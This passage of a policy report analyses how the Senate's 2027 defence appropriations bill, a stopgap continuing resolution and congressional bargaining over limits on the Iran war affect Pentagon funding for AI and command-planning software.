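The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion, equal to about a fifth of the $350 billion, into its regular defence bill. The administration had first requested this as one-time money. The committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on munitions, drones and other priorities depended on steady yearly increases, and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone."

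This argument applies especially to software. The Pentagon can buy a drone once and keep it for years, though it still has to maintain it, but a software subscription stops working when the payments stop, and users lose a tool they may have built their routines around. Regular appropriations therefore suit subscriptions much better than reconciliation money does, provided that Congress puts enough in the operating accounts.

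But the additions the committee highlighted were mostly for weapons and other hardware, including $47.2 billion for munitions and $32 billion for defensive interceptors. They also included $170 million to develop and integrate air and missile defence software, which is different from the planning tools Onebrief sells to headquarters. The committee added about $92 billion to its priorities while keeping the bill's total almost equal to the request, so it must have taken a similar amount from elsewhere. Its enthusiasm for new technology therefore does not show that command software got more money.

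The bill was also far from becoming law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a staff draft, dated November 15, for committee members to debate and amend. The House would then have to agree to a common version.

### Limits of the stopgap

The Pentagon had no 2027 budget when the new financial year began on October 1, so it operated under a stopgap, formally called a continuing resolution. The House had first voted for one lasting until December 4, while the Senate chose December 11. In early September the House passed a stopgap with the December 11 date. NOTUS's *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* reported that the stopgap did little for the Pentagon's financial problems.

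Such delays are normal. By CSIS's count, the Pentagon has started 21 of the 27 financial years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown. Under a stopgap, it usually cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception. This stopgap also continued only the regular 2026 budget and none of the reconciliation money. McCusker calculated that the Pentagon would have more than $150 billion less than it had requested and planned for 2027, or about $400 million less per day.

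The effect on AI depends on how each programme was funded before:

- A command that already paid for software from its regular operating account can normally renew it, if the account has enough money.
- A new AI programme generally has to wait for a full budget or an exception.
- A programme that relied on reconciliation money gets nothing more from the stopgap, but it can go on using what remains of its original funds.

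Suppose a headquarters tested an AI agent in the summer with some of the $127 million that the reconciliation plan gives to such trials. If the test went well, the command might want to start using the agent daily in October. That would require operating money, and the stopgap holds regular funding at last year's level. If the Pentagon's lawyers counted the wider use as a new programme, the command could not start it without an exception.

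The stopgap also caused a timing problem for NSPM-11. It took effect two days before the October 3 deadline for agencies to revise their procedures for buying the most advanced models. Even an agency that met the deadline might have had a faster way to buy AI but no authority to start a new programme with it.

### Munitions money in exchange for limits on the war

The Pentagon's need for money gave Democrats leverage after their midterm victories. In November, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg met privately with Senate Republicans to argue for more funds, according to *Pentagon Funding Crisis Gives Democrats Leverage To Kill Iran War Spending* (Prior, 2026). Lackey had named Feinberg in July as one of the leaders who could turn the June directives into working technology. The public debate after the meeting was about missiles.

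Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them. Their proposal would allow defensive operations but require the administration to notify Congress of them within three days. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reported that Democrats were willing to approve some of the extra money for munitions in exchange. A senior Pentagon official estimated that munitions would require $45 billion, more than twice the $21 billion in the June request (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hegseth presses Congress for funding as Pentagon identifies $45 billion munitions gap* (2026), citing Bloomberg).

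Money for munitions would not directly help a command pay for software. A ban on offensive operations might help a little, because fewer flights and shorter deployments would draw less from the operating accounts. But the administration could try to get around the ban, since Trump has repeatedly called the war defensive. Democrats acknowledged this risk.

The bargain was also hard to pass. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune planned to combine the funding bill with the defence authorisation act and other legislation. Thune said committees in both chambers had agreed on the bills in the package. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and the conservative House Freedom Caucus called the Senate's plan "a mess". Cole said he would not support limits on the president's power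 to act in Iran.

Senate Democrats said on December 8 that they were close to a deal with the White House, though the naval blockade of Iran was still a major obstacle (Willemyns 2026, *Senate Democrats Say Deal Near on Funding Bill With Iran War Limits*). The stopgap was due to expire on December 11. If the talks failed, Congress could extend current funding and postpone the argument about the war. DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee in the new Congress, favoured a stopgap until about March 19 (Rainey 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*). Unless Congress made exceptions, a stopgap of that length would keep the Pentagon from starting new programmes for nearly half of the financial year.
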